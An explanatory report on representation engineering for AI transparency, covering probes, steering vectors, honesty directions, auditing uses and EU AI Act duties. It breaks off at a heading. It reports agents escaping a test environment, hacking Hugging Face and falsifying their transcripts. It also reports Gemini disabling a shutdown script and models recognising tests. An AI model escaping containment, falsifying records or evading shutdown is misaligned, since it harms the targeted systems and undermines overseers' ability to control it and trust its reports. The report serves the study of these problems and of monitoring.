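# Using representation engineering to make language models more transparent

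## What representation engineering is and where it came from

Representation engineering is a set of methods for finding out what a language model represents internally while it processes text, and for changing those representations to change its behavior. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. To make a prediction, it computes a great many intermediate numbers that its users never see. Researchers record those numbers, look for patterns that accompany a concept such as honesty or refusal, and sometimes alter the patterns during the computation.

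Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced the name in *Representation Engineering* in October 2023. A page for lay readers, also titled *Representation Engineering*, from the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit where several of them work, likens the method to an MRI scan. A researcher asks a model a question and tells it to answer truthfully, asks again and tells it to lie, then compares its internal state in the two cases. The analogy is imperfect because a brain scanner gives a coarse, indirect picture, whereas anyone who runs a model can copy all its internal numbers exactly, and the hard part is working out what they mean.

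### From text to activations

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) divides a transformer's work into five steps. First, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and gives each one an ID from a fixed vocabulary. In Braun's example, "cat" becomes 1777. Second, a lookup table converts the ID into a long list of numbers, called the token's embedding. Third, a stack of layers adjusts the list based on the other tokens. Fourth, the model uses the final list to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Fifth, the software picks a token, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

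GPT-3, a large model of 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how the layers connect in terms that most later work has adopted. At every token position runs a vector, the residual stream. A layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in:

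$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the stream before layer $l$, and $F_l$ is the function that layer computes. Since each layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. What an early layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so one can hope to find a concept by examining the stream at an intermediate layer.

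An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A 96-layer model processing a 1,000-token prompt produces 96,000 of these lists in the residual stream alone. Each list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Nearly everything in representation engineering is geometry in that space.

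Not all models still have a single stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes two open models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters, that carry several parallel streams at each position. The update becomes $X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$, where $A_l$ blends the streams into a single input for the layer, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output across the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not carry over directly. They trained a small four-stream model, deleted the streams in pairs, and measured how much of the damage to its predictions they could undo by restoring one stream of the pair. For one pair, restoring the first stream undid 82% of the damage and restoring the second only 67%, although the two streams were similar by a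 standard measure. Someone who reads a concept from just one stream of such a model could easily pick the less informative one.

### Directions and the dot product

A direction is a vector in activation space that someone proposes as standing for a concept. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the stream's whole space, adjusting the matrices that act on it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. There is thus little reason to expect a single entry in the list, such as number 512, to mean anything by itself. A concept may well be spread across all the entries, which is why researchers look for directions instead of single entries.

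The dot product measures how far an activation points along a direction. To compute it, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. In a toy space of three dimensions, the direction $d = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ has length one. The activation $(2, 1, 3)$ has a dot product with $d$ of $1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6$, and the activation $(2, 1, -1)$ has one of $1.2 + 0 - 0.8 = 0.4$. If $d$ stood for positive sentiment, the first activation would contain a lot of it and the second hardly any. One can split any activation $a$ into a part along $d$ and a part at right angles to it, $a = a_\perp + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ is the dot product of $a$ and $d$.

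The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical claim that concepts lie along directions. Its weak form is that some concepts do, approximately, and its strong form is that all or nearly all do. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, find much better support for the weak form. Braun calls the strong form almost certainly false for transformers.

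Even where the weak form holds, directions can overlap. If two directions are not at right angles, moving an activation along one also moves it along the other. For example, researchers have found that pushing a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions that are all at right angles to each other. Many researchers suspect that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, in which case some overlap is unavoidable.

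### Reading and steering

Reading means inferring from activations what a model is representing. In the simplest version one takes the dot product of an activation with a direction and treats the result as a score for the concept. Steering means changing activations while the model runs in order to change its behaviour. The simplest version adds a vector, the steering vector $v$, at some strength $c$:

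$$a' = a + c\,v$$

In the toy example, adding $2d$ to the activation $(2, 1, -1)$ gives $(3.2, 1, 0.6)$ and raises the score along $d$ from 0.4 to 2.4. The part at right angles to $d$ does not change. Both operations require white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. Researchers usually find the direction by comparing activations on inputs that contain the concept with activations on inputs that lack it.

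Studying a model's text output requires only black-box access, meaning access to its inputs and outputs. The output doesn't reveal anything the model represented that never affected the tokens it produced, and a false statement made in error can look the same as one made despite accurate information inside the model. Representation reading is an attempt to recover this missing information.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) sorts the ways of influencing a trained model by where they intervene. Prompting changes the input, which affects the activations only through the model's own computation. Fine-tuning changes the weights, the learned numbers that define the model, through further training. Other methods change how the next token is chosen. Steering changes the activations directly and leaves the prompt and weights alone. An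 operator can turn it up, down or off from one request to the next.

Turner and colleagues suspected that steering could also bring out abilities that no prompt could. They imagined a model that had learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. If nobody in its training data wrote eloquent mathematics, the model should assign such prose a low probability whatever the prompt, if it imitates accurately. Activating its internal mechanisms for eloquence and mathematics together might still produce it. This was a conjecture, and their experiments concerned simpler properties such as topic and sentiment.

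The line between steering and fine-tuning is not sharp. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) notes that adding a fixed vector to the output of a feed-forward layer is equivalent to changing that layer's bias term, which is one of the model's weights. Someone could therefore save the steered model as a new model that behaves identically. In such a case, the two methods differ in how they arrive at the change. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts weights until the outputs look right, whereas steering starts from a hypothesis about what some part of the activation represents.

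A reading is a score, so acting on it requires choosing a threshold above which to raise an alarm. The true-positive rate is the share of bad cases, such as lies, that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases, such as honest answers, that it flags. A detector that flags 45 of 50 lies and 30 of 1,000 honest answers has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so an operator can't work out from it alone how many false alarms to expect.

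### Origins

Arithmetic on representations began with single words. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) examined the vectors that a small neural language model had learned for each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a vector very close to the one for "queen". The method correctly answered almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogy questions, which was impressive for a model that nobody had trained on analogies. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) followed with models designed to preserve such regularities.

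Each word had one vector regardless of the sentence around it, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money shared the same one. Truth is a property of whole statements, and a fixed vector for "flat" cannot reflect whether the sentence is about a table or the Earth. A transformer's activations depend on context, so it is at least possible to look for concepts like truth in them.

The next development was the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear probe to each layer of image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers because they take measurements at many places without changing the network. In ResNet-50, probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, with almost no increases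 along the way. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before any training. A probe can evidently succeed on a network that has learned nothing, so a low error shows that a linear classifier can extract the information, but not that the network uses it.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) partly closed that gap, again in image models. Users defined a concept by collecting examples, such as photographs of striped things, and the method derived a direction from them. The researchers then calculated whether a classifier's score for "zebra" would rise if they moved the activation slightly in the striped direction, and reported the share of zebra pictures for which it would. This measures the concept's effect on the output, not just whether the information is present. Random images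 also yield a direction, so the researchers repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random counterexamples, and kept only the concepts whose scores stayed consistent.

Changing a model's activations to change its output also started with images, where researchers found a direction that added smiles to generated faces. For text, early methods had to search for a suitable vector by optimisation, sometimes separately for each sentence. In August 2023 Turner and colleagues showed that subtraction could be enough to find one. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", took the difference between the activations at one layer, and added a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model continued a different text. The unsteered model completed "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model completed it with a declaration of love. When they added a vector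 for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model that is very small by present standards, more than 90% of continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it.

Two months later, Zou and colleagues combined these lines of work and divided the new field into representation reading and representation control, which covers what this report calls steering. They studied representations instead of individual neurons or circuits, and applied the same few techniques to honesty, power-seeking, emotion, bias and memorised text. Using these techniques to raise honesty improved accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They distinguished their work from that of Turner and colleagues because they sought insight from reading as well as control, and included methods that train small additions to the weights. They also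 warned, as later work has had reason to repeat, that a direction that works for reading may not work for control.

### What the name covers now

Two surveys from early 2025 define the field differently. Wehner and colleagues, who reviewed more than 130 papers, most of them less than a year old, define representation engineering as manipulating a model's representations in order to control its behaviour. Their definition includes changes to the weights that are meant to shift a representation, but excludes learned prompts, methods that act on the choice of tokens, and activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation entirely with one from another run. They count finding the representation as the first step towards control. Bartoszcze and colleagues keep the older division, in which reading representations is half of the field. The difference matters for transparency because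 the narrower definition excludes monitors that read activations without changing them.

Researchers use the labels loosely. Braun treats "activation engineering" and "representation engineering" as synonyms. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) used "activation steering" more precisely, to mean adding vectors to activations at inference time, but the term now often refers to the whole field. *REVEAL* (October 2026), a paper on the behaviour of AI agents, classed both probing for truth and steering as representation engineering. Probing is seven years older than the name "representation engineering", and many papers on probing never use that name, so much of the best evidence about reading representations appears under "probes" or "activation monitoring".

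## What transparency asks for, and from whom

Whether a reading or a steering experiment makes a model more transparent depends on who wants to know something and what they intend to do with the answer. Zou and colleagues hoped that transparency would bring a deeper understanding of models' decisions, more accountability, and the discovery of hazards such as hidden capabilities. These are separate jobs, and evidence that is good enough for one can be useless for another. Five uses come up often:

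| Use | Who asks | What reading or steering could supply | What the answer has to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining one decision | The affected person, or a court | Signs that the model represented some fact about the person, and a rerun with that representation changed | Be right about the cause in this one case |
| Monitoring a running system | The operator | A score for each request or action | Catch enough bad cases without more false alarms than staff can check |
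| Auditing a model before release | The developer, an outside auditor or a regulator | Leads on behaviour that ordinary tests miss, and experiments to follow them up | Support a forecast about situations nobody has tested |
| Investigating an incident | The developer, the victims or the authorities | Evidence of what the model represented as it acted | Establish what happened and rule out rival explanations |
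| Showing users what a system assumes about them | Users | A live display of inferred traits, with controls to change them | Match the model's internal picture and make sense to a lay person |

### A refused loan and a release decision

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and the model recommends refusing one. The applicant wants to know why, perhaps to contest the refusal. A probe with 97% accuracy indicates that the model classed the applicant as poor. The probe may be wrong in this case, since the 97% is an average over other people. Even if it is right, the model may not have based its recommendation on that classification, because a model can represent a fact without using it.

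The bank could also rerun the application while steering the model towards representing the applicant as wealthy. If the recommendation flips, the representation probably mattered, although steering may also have changed something else because directions overlap. Often a simpler test is to change one line of the application, such as the postcode, and run it again, which needs only black-box access. The model's internals are most useful when the suspected factor doesn't appear in any single line, such as an ethnic background that the model inferred from a name, a school and an address together.

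An auditor who advises on whether to release a model can start from much weaker evidence. If a reading suggests that the model recognised a test, the auditor can check this with other experiments, and a few false leads would waste some working days without denying anyone a loan. The auditor's conclusion is still harder to reach than the bank's, because it is a forecast about millions of future conversations, and a probe may find nothing because it measures the wrong thing. The same probe could therefore be useful in an audit but not to the applicant.

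### A dashboard for users

Chatbots adjust their answers to what they infer about the user, who usually can't tell. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a display that shows the chatbot's inferences about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the chat. It was built for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta that is far behind current ones.

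"Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI" describes linear probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama 2 chat model. The researchers found no suitable set of real conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and the Llama model play users of each type, which produced 13,900 synthetic conversations. They then trained one probe for each category of each trait. To use the probes, they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message and applied the probes to the activation at the final token. On held-out conversations, accuracy at the best layer was between 94% and 98%, depending on the trait.

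The researchers trained a second set of probes on the last token of the user's own message, with nothing appended, and these still reached 91% to 96%. This is evidence against the concern that the appended sentence prompts the model to guess at something it would otherwise never have considered.

The second set of probes also worked better for steering. For each trait, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model towards opposite ends of the trait and used GPT-4 to judge which answer belonged to which end. Its judgments were correct for 93% to 100% of the questions with the second set and for 80% to 93% with the first. One of the less obvious effects appeared when someone asked about getting to Hawaii. The unsteered model's answer included both direct and connecting flights, but when the model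 was steered towards a user of low socioeconomic status, its answer was that there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people, 11 women and 8 men, then tried the dashboard. Sixteen of them were students or researchers. They asked a chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They had no dashboard for one task, could see it for another, and for the remaining task could also change what it showed and get a new answer. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard matched participants' reports of their age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

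Most participants liked it. On average, participants rated their desire to see the model's picture of them at 6.11 out of 7. But five were uncomfortable with the inferences, and seven worried about privacy. Nearly half noticed biased answers. One man had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Three participants got fuller answers when they set their gender to male. Participants tended to trust the chatbot more when its picture of them was accurate, and often less after they noticed it stereotyping. This is a good result, because a transparency tool should lower trust when trust is misplaced.

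The 78% figure depends on both whether the model's picture of the user is true and whether the display shows that picture faithfully. When the dashboard identified one man as a woman, the chatbot suggested dresses, so the display was right about the model even though it was wrong about him. Transparency depends on how faithfully the display reflects the model, which a comparison with users' own reports can't measure. The steering tests come closer, but the most successful ones used the second set of probes, while the display used the first. A user who changes a setting is therefore reading from one set of vectors and steering with another. The researchers also assumed that the four traits are independent inside the model, and they tested only one model with a small, highly educated group of users. They didn't ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so nobody knows how accurate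 that reading was for real people.

Newer tools could show much more than four fixed traits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. The descriptions included user traits, such as gender and occupation, that the conversation only implied. The team released trained versions for popular open models, so a developer could try building a free-text dashboard. It would be harder to validate than four percentages, because a fluent description can include details that are not in the activation.

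### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's October 2026 timeline, *AI Act*, but several parts started earlier or will start later. In the Act, "transparency" mostly means disclosure and documentation.

Article 50, now in force, requires providers of chatbots to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial in a form that machines can detect. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the amendments of July 2026 did not change the general start date for these duties. Systems already on the market by August had until 2 December to start marking their output. Article 50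 does not require companies to tell users what a chatbot has inferred about their age or education.

Developers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, have had documentation duties since August 2025. They must give the authorities details such as a model's design, training and testing on request, and pass some information to businesses that build on the model. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a reproduction of the amended text, gives August 2027 as the deadline for models on the market before August 2025. These duties don't cover activations either.

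The rules for high-risk systems matter most to the loan applicant. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that denies people loans among the high-risk uses. Article 13 will require providers to design such systems so that the businesses using them can interpret the output. That duty was due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list.

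Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output seriously affects them. They can ask the business that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The amendments didn't change this article, so formally it has applied since August 2026. However, it covers only systems classified as high-risk, and the classification rules don't apply until December 2027. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems that are on the market before then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An applicant refused a loan today would have trouble relying on Article 86, and might do better with the EU's data-protection law, which already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions.

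Even once Article 86 takes full effect, a bank could probably comply by explaining that a model scored the application and that income and existing debt counted most. The duty falls on the bank, and a bank that rents a model over the internet has no access to the model's activations.

So the Act requires no one to read a model's internals, though its inspection powers may allow regulators to do so. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request technical access to them, including source code. Article 75a, which the European Union added in 2026, lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to give access to their AI systems and explain them. The Office can also appoint outside experts to help. This power covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems within very large online platforms and search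 engines. Neither article mentions activations, so an inspector and a company could disagree about whether access to a system includes them.

### Who can look inside

Anyone with the hardware can record the activations of an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights. The hardware is an obstacle for the largest of these models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. With closed models, only the developer's staff and outsiders the developer approves have white-box access, though European inspectors might be able to demand it.

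Outside investigators may not see a model's internals even when a company gives them access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. By Henry's account, they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. METR found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. Henry searched METR's and OpenAI's reports for the word "activation" and did not find it in either.

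If investigators have a model's weights and the exact transcript of an incident, they can recompute the activations by running the text through the model again, so nobody has to save them at the time. Developers would have to keep even their abandoned research models in working order. The transcript also has to be authentic, because running a forged one would produce the model's activations on the forged text rather than those from the incident.

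Henry suggests that outsiders run a smaller open-weight model on the same inputs and read its representations instead. This might work for the dashboard, since many models will infer similar things about a user from the same messages. But it is poor evidence of what a particular closed model represented when it broke into someone's servers.

### Whether transparency requires knowing mechanisms

Even someone with full access to a model has to decide what to look for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer a network into something like source code by identifying its parts and tracing the circuits through which they produce the output. Zou and colleagues presented representation engineering as an alternative. In their view, much of the transparency needed for safety can come from studying representations directly, without knowing the circuits that compute them.

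Zou and colleagues took their terms from a dispute in neuroscience. On the Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, cognition results from connections between individual neurons, and researchers explain it by tracing circuits. On the Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, cognition is the product of representational spaces, which are implemented by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Researchers who hold this view study those spaces and how activity moves through them, not the connections between individual neurons. Zou and colleagues also cited the physicist P. W. Anderson's essay "More Is Different", which argued that complex phenomena need explanations at their own level. Meteorologists, for example, understand a good deal about storms without following each molecule of air.

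"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" gave two reasons not to rely on circuits. The first was that finding a circuit took a lot of manual work, and the known circuits in language models explained small abilities, such as picking the right name to complete a sentence about who gave something to whom. The second was that circuits were unlikely ever to explain a network fully, because some image networks keep working after researchers delete entire layers, and language models are similarly robust. The paper called this robustness incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

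The practical objection to circuit diagrams was fair in 2023, but the theoretical one goes further than the evidence. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so deleting a layer leaves the other contributions in place, and later layers may contain backups for what is missing. A circuit diagram can include those backups, though it would be messier and perhaps too large to use, which is again a practical objection. The comparison with neuroscience doesn't settle the matter either, because researchers can rerun a model with one connection cut, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

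People have hoped that fully reverse-engineering a model would provide a kind of assurance that separate readings can't. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue that understanding mechanisms would help people monitor and control AI systems and know when to trust them. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described the goal as a highly accurate MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. The Center for AI Safety also used an MRI analogy, but meant something more modest. An auditor can use a direction for deception only to check for a problem that someone has already thought of. A complete account of the mechanisms would include the problems nobody suspected, and would give the auditor some basis for predicting behaviour in situations unlike any in the tests.

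Nobody has such an account of a large language model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues in a recent essay that most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters can now be understood. But as Henry notes, the essay's figures come from preliminary audits, and its example from a trillion-parameter model is a hand-picked slice.

Two leading laboratories have meanwhile moved away from the goal of a complete account. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped pursuing it. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction has a clear meaning. They had predicted that a probe built from these directions would work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly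 didn't. They still find the technique useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but they recommend building a dataset for the purpose when researchers already know what they want to study.

The team now wants researchers to choose a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal, and to try the simplest methods on it first. Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which simple steering partly corrected for the model's awareness that it was being tested, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In another example, the simplest method did not use the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, which looked like resistance to shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When they stated in the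 prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

One commenter on the post objected that important science rarely starts from a plan for its use, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true and want part of the field to keep working without such a plan, though they disagree among themselves about how large that part should be. But they argue that researchers already find curiosity-driven work the most appealing, so it probably gets more than its share of effort.

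Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. It used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing the steps down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so people who monitor only the text will miss more. Another is the series of recent incidents, where the investigation often depends on what the model was representing when it acted.

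*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the DeepMind position, argues that measurable tasks crowd out understanding. Researchers who study internals take on extra overhead and must compete with black-box methods that avoid it, so only work that scores well survives, whether or not anyone learns how the model functions. On this view, researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the score. For monitoring, the score is the easy choice, because an operator can use it without knowing why it works, as long as it keeps working on new traffic. An auditor has no new traffic to check against before release, so the lack of a mechanistic account matters most in audits.

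## Reading a concept from activations with a direction

Reading a concept from a model's activations requires a direction for that concept. Zou and colleagues find one with a procedure they call linear artificial tomography, a name that continues the comparison with brain scans. They show the model a set of texts, record its activations, and look for the direction that best accounts for the differences among those activations.

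### The tomography procedure

The first step is to collect stimuli, which are short texts that contain the concept to different degrees, and place each in a template that prompts the model to assess the concept. For truthfulness, the stimuli could be questions with true or false answers. The template opens with "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", gives a question and an answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The model must assess the answer to predict the next word well, so its activations at that point should reflect the assessment. Zou and colleagues found that vivid examples alone did not guarantee a clear response. With the template, even unlabelled texts worked, as did texts written by the model itself.

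The second step is to record activations at a chosen token and layer. By default, the researchers used the last token of the template, just before the model would answer. Another option is the token that names the concept, such as "truth". Either way, each stimulus yields one vector per layer.

In the third step, the researchers sort the stimuli into pairs, subtract one activation from the other within each pair, and normalise the differences. They then use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. This direction, the first principal component, is the reading vector $v$. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough.

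Subtracting one activation in a pair from the other removes whatever they share, such as the effects of the template's wording. If the pair uses the same question, once with a true answer and once with a false one, most of what remains should concern truthfulness. If the pairs are random, the differences also reflect topic, length and style, and the method relies on the concept being the largest difference that recurs across pairs. Zou and colleagues got better results from closely matched pairs, but random pairs often worked well enough.

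PCA can't determine which end of $v$ means "more truthful", because $v$ and $-v$ fit the data equally well. The researchers used a few labelled examples to set the sign and choose the layer, so the procedure needs some labels even though they call it unsupervised. To score a new text $x$, they put it in the same template, record the activation $a(x)$ at the same token and layer, normalise it in the same way as in training, and take the dot product:

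$$\text{score}(x) = v \cdot a(x)$$

In one experiment, researchers found a direction for probability and another for risk, using 50 pairs of short scenarios for each, and used 25 more pairs to choose which layer to read from. On new pairs, they could use these directions to identify the more likely event 92.6% of the time and the riskier one 90.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Templates for things a model does

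Truthfulness and risk are properties of a text that the model reads, whereas lying is a process the model carries out, which Zou and colleagues call a function. A model can assess someone else's lie without lying itself, so a reading vector for lying has to come from activations recorded while the model lies, or at least role-plays lying.

The template for functions therefore contains an instruction for a chat model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. Both versions end with the same statement as the model's reply, so any difference between their activations must come from the instruction. The researchers record an activation at every token of the reply, because the model has to keep performing the function as it generates each one. A reply of 20 tokens gives 20 pairs of activations.

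Subtracting the dishonest activation from the honest one in every pair gives difference vectors that all point in roughly the same direction. PCA normally begins by subtracting the average, which would remove the direction the researchers want. They avoid this by reversing the sign of every second difference. Half the vectors then point towards honesty and half away from it, so most of the variation lies along the line between them.

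Researchers can use a vector for honesty to score every token at every layer and display the scores as a grid. Zou and colleagues did this for two replies by Vicuna-33B, an open model from 2023. In one, the model admitted copying a friend's homework. In the other, it said it had killed someone and would tell the police it was self-defence. The second grid showed much more dishonesty, but killing differs from copying homework in many ways besides honesty, so the comparison is only an illustration. Another weakness is that a vector built from the pairs might represent playing a dishonest character. Further experiments are needed to establish whether a direction really represents the concept.

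### Other ways to find a direction

Zou and colleagues compared five linear methods, including PCA. All five produce a vector that is used in the same way, but they need different amounts of human labelling.

| Method | How it finds the direction | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt difference | Subtracts the activation on a word from that on its opposite, such as "Hate" from "Love" | None, apart from the choice of words |
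| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other | One for every example |
| Logistic regression | Adjusts a weight for each entry of the activation until the scores separate the classes as well as possible | One for every example |
| PCA | Finds the direction of greatest variation, among the activations or among differences within pairs | A few, to set the sign and choose the layer |
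| K-means | Sorts the activations into two clusters and subtracts one centre from the other | A few, to tell which cluster is which |

Wehner and colleagues describe the stimuli more generally as texts whose relation to the concept is positive, negative, neutral or unknown. Difference in means and logistic regression require the researcher to know which texts are positive and which are negative. PCA and K-means can start from unlabeled texts, which matters most when labels are expensive or people can't be trusted to label accurately. But both methods find whatever varies most, which may be the topic or length of the text rather than the concept.

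CCS, an earlier method, also finds its direction without labels, by searching for one that gives consistent answers to a statement and its negation. Zou and colleagues compared CCS with tomography on six language tasks, using an older type of model that reads text but doesn't continue it. Tomography averaged 82% accuracy and CCS averaged 69%.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model's activations had only two entries. A researcher records (3, 1) and (2, 2) when the model is honest, and (1, 1) and (0, 2) when it is dishonest. The honest average is (2.5, 1.5) and the dishonest average is (0.5, 1.5), so the difference in means is

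$$v = (2.5, 1.5) - (0.5, 1.5) = (2, 0)$$

The honest activations score 6 and 4, and the dishonest ones score 2 and 0. The two classes average 5 and 1, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 3. A new activation of (2, 5) scores $2 \times 2 + 0 \times 5 = 4$, which is above the threshold, so the researcher classes it as honest.

That verdict may be unreliable. The second entry of the new activation is 5, but it never exceeded 2 in the examples, so the model may be doing something that none of them covered. The score doesn't reflect this difference because the second entry of $v$ is zero.

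Given the same four examples, logistic regression can find a different direction. Within each class, the second entry of the activation rises by one when the first falls by one. These changes cancel out along the direction (1, 1), so both honest activations score 4 and both dishonest ones score 2. Logistic regression approaches this direction when the penalty on large weights is very light, and moves towards the difference in means as the penalty gets heavier.

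The direction PCA finds depends on how the activations are paired. If the researcher pairs (3, 1) with (1, 1) and (2, 2) with (0, 2), both differences are (2, 0), and after reversing one of them, PCA finds the same direction as the difference in means. But random pairing might pair the two honest activations with each other and the two dishonest ones with each other. The differences would then lie along (1, −1) and wouldn't come from honesty, because both activations in each pair have the same label.

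| Activation | Type | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, 1) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | Honest | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | Honest | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Dishonest | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | Dishonest | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Midpoint threshold | | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (2, 5) | New | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| (0, 5) | New | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The first two directions separate the four examples perfectly but give different results for (0, 5), and we can't tell from the examples which result is right. Real activations have thousands of entries, and researchers often have only a few dozen examples, so many directions will separate the examples perfectly.

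Simple methods often do well in practice. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compares logistic regression with a small neural network at detecting hallucinations, false content that a model makes up. Unlike a single direction, a neural network can draw a curved boundary between the classes. Both detectors averaged 0.952 across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, and they never differed by more than 0.002. Both used the best layer, chosen after seeing the results. As the title suggests, the two classes seem to differ mainly in their average activation. If so, subtracting one average from the other should be a good way to find the direction.

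A text of many tokens yields many activations. The simplest way to combine them is to average their scores, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses as a baseline. More elaborate designs exist for long inputs.

The threshold needs more maintenance than the direction. According to *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), after a model update a probe can rank texts almost exactly as well as before, but its old threshold no longer gives the intended false-positive rate. Resetting the threshold solved the problem in all nine main tests.

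### The TruthfulQA results

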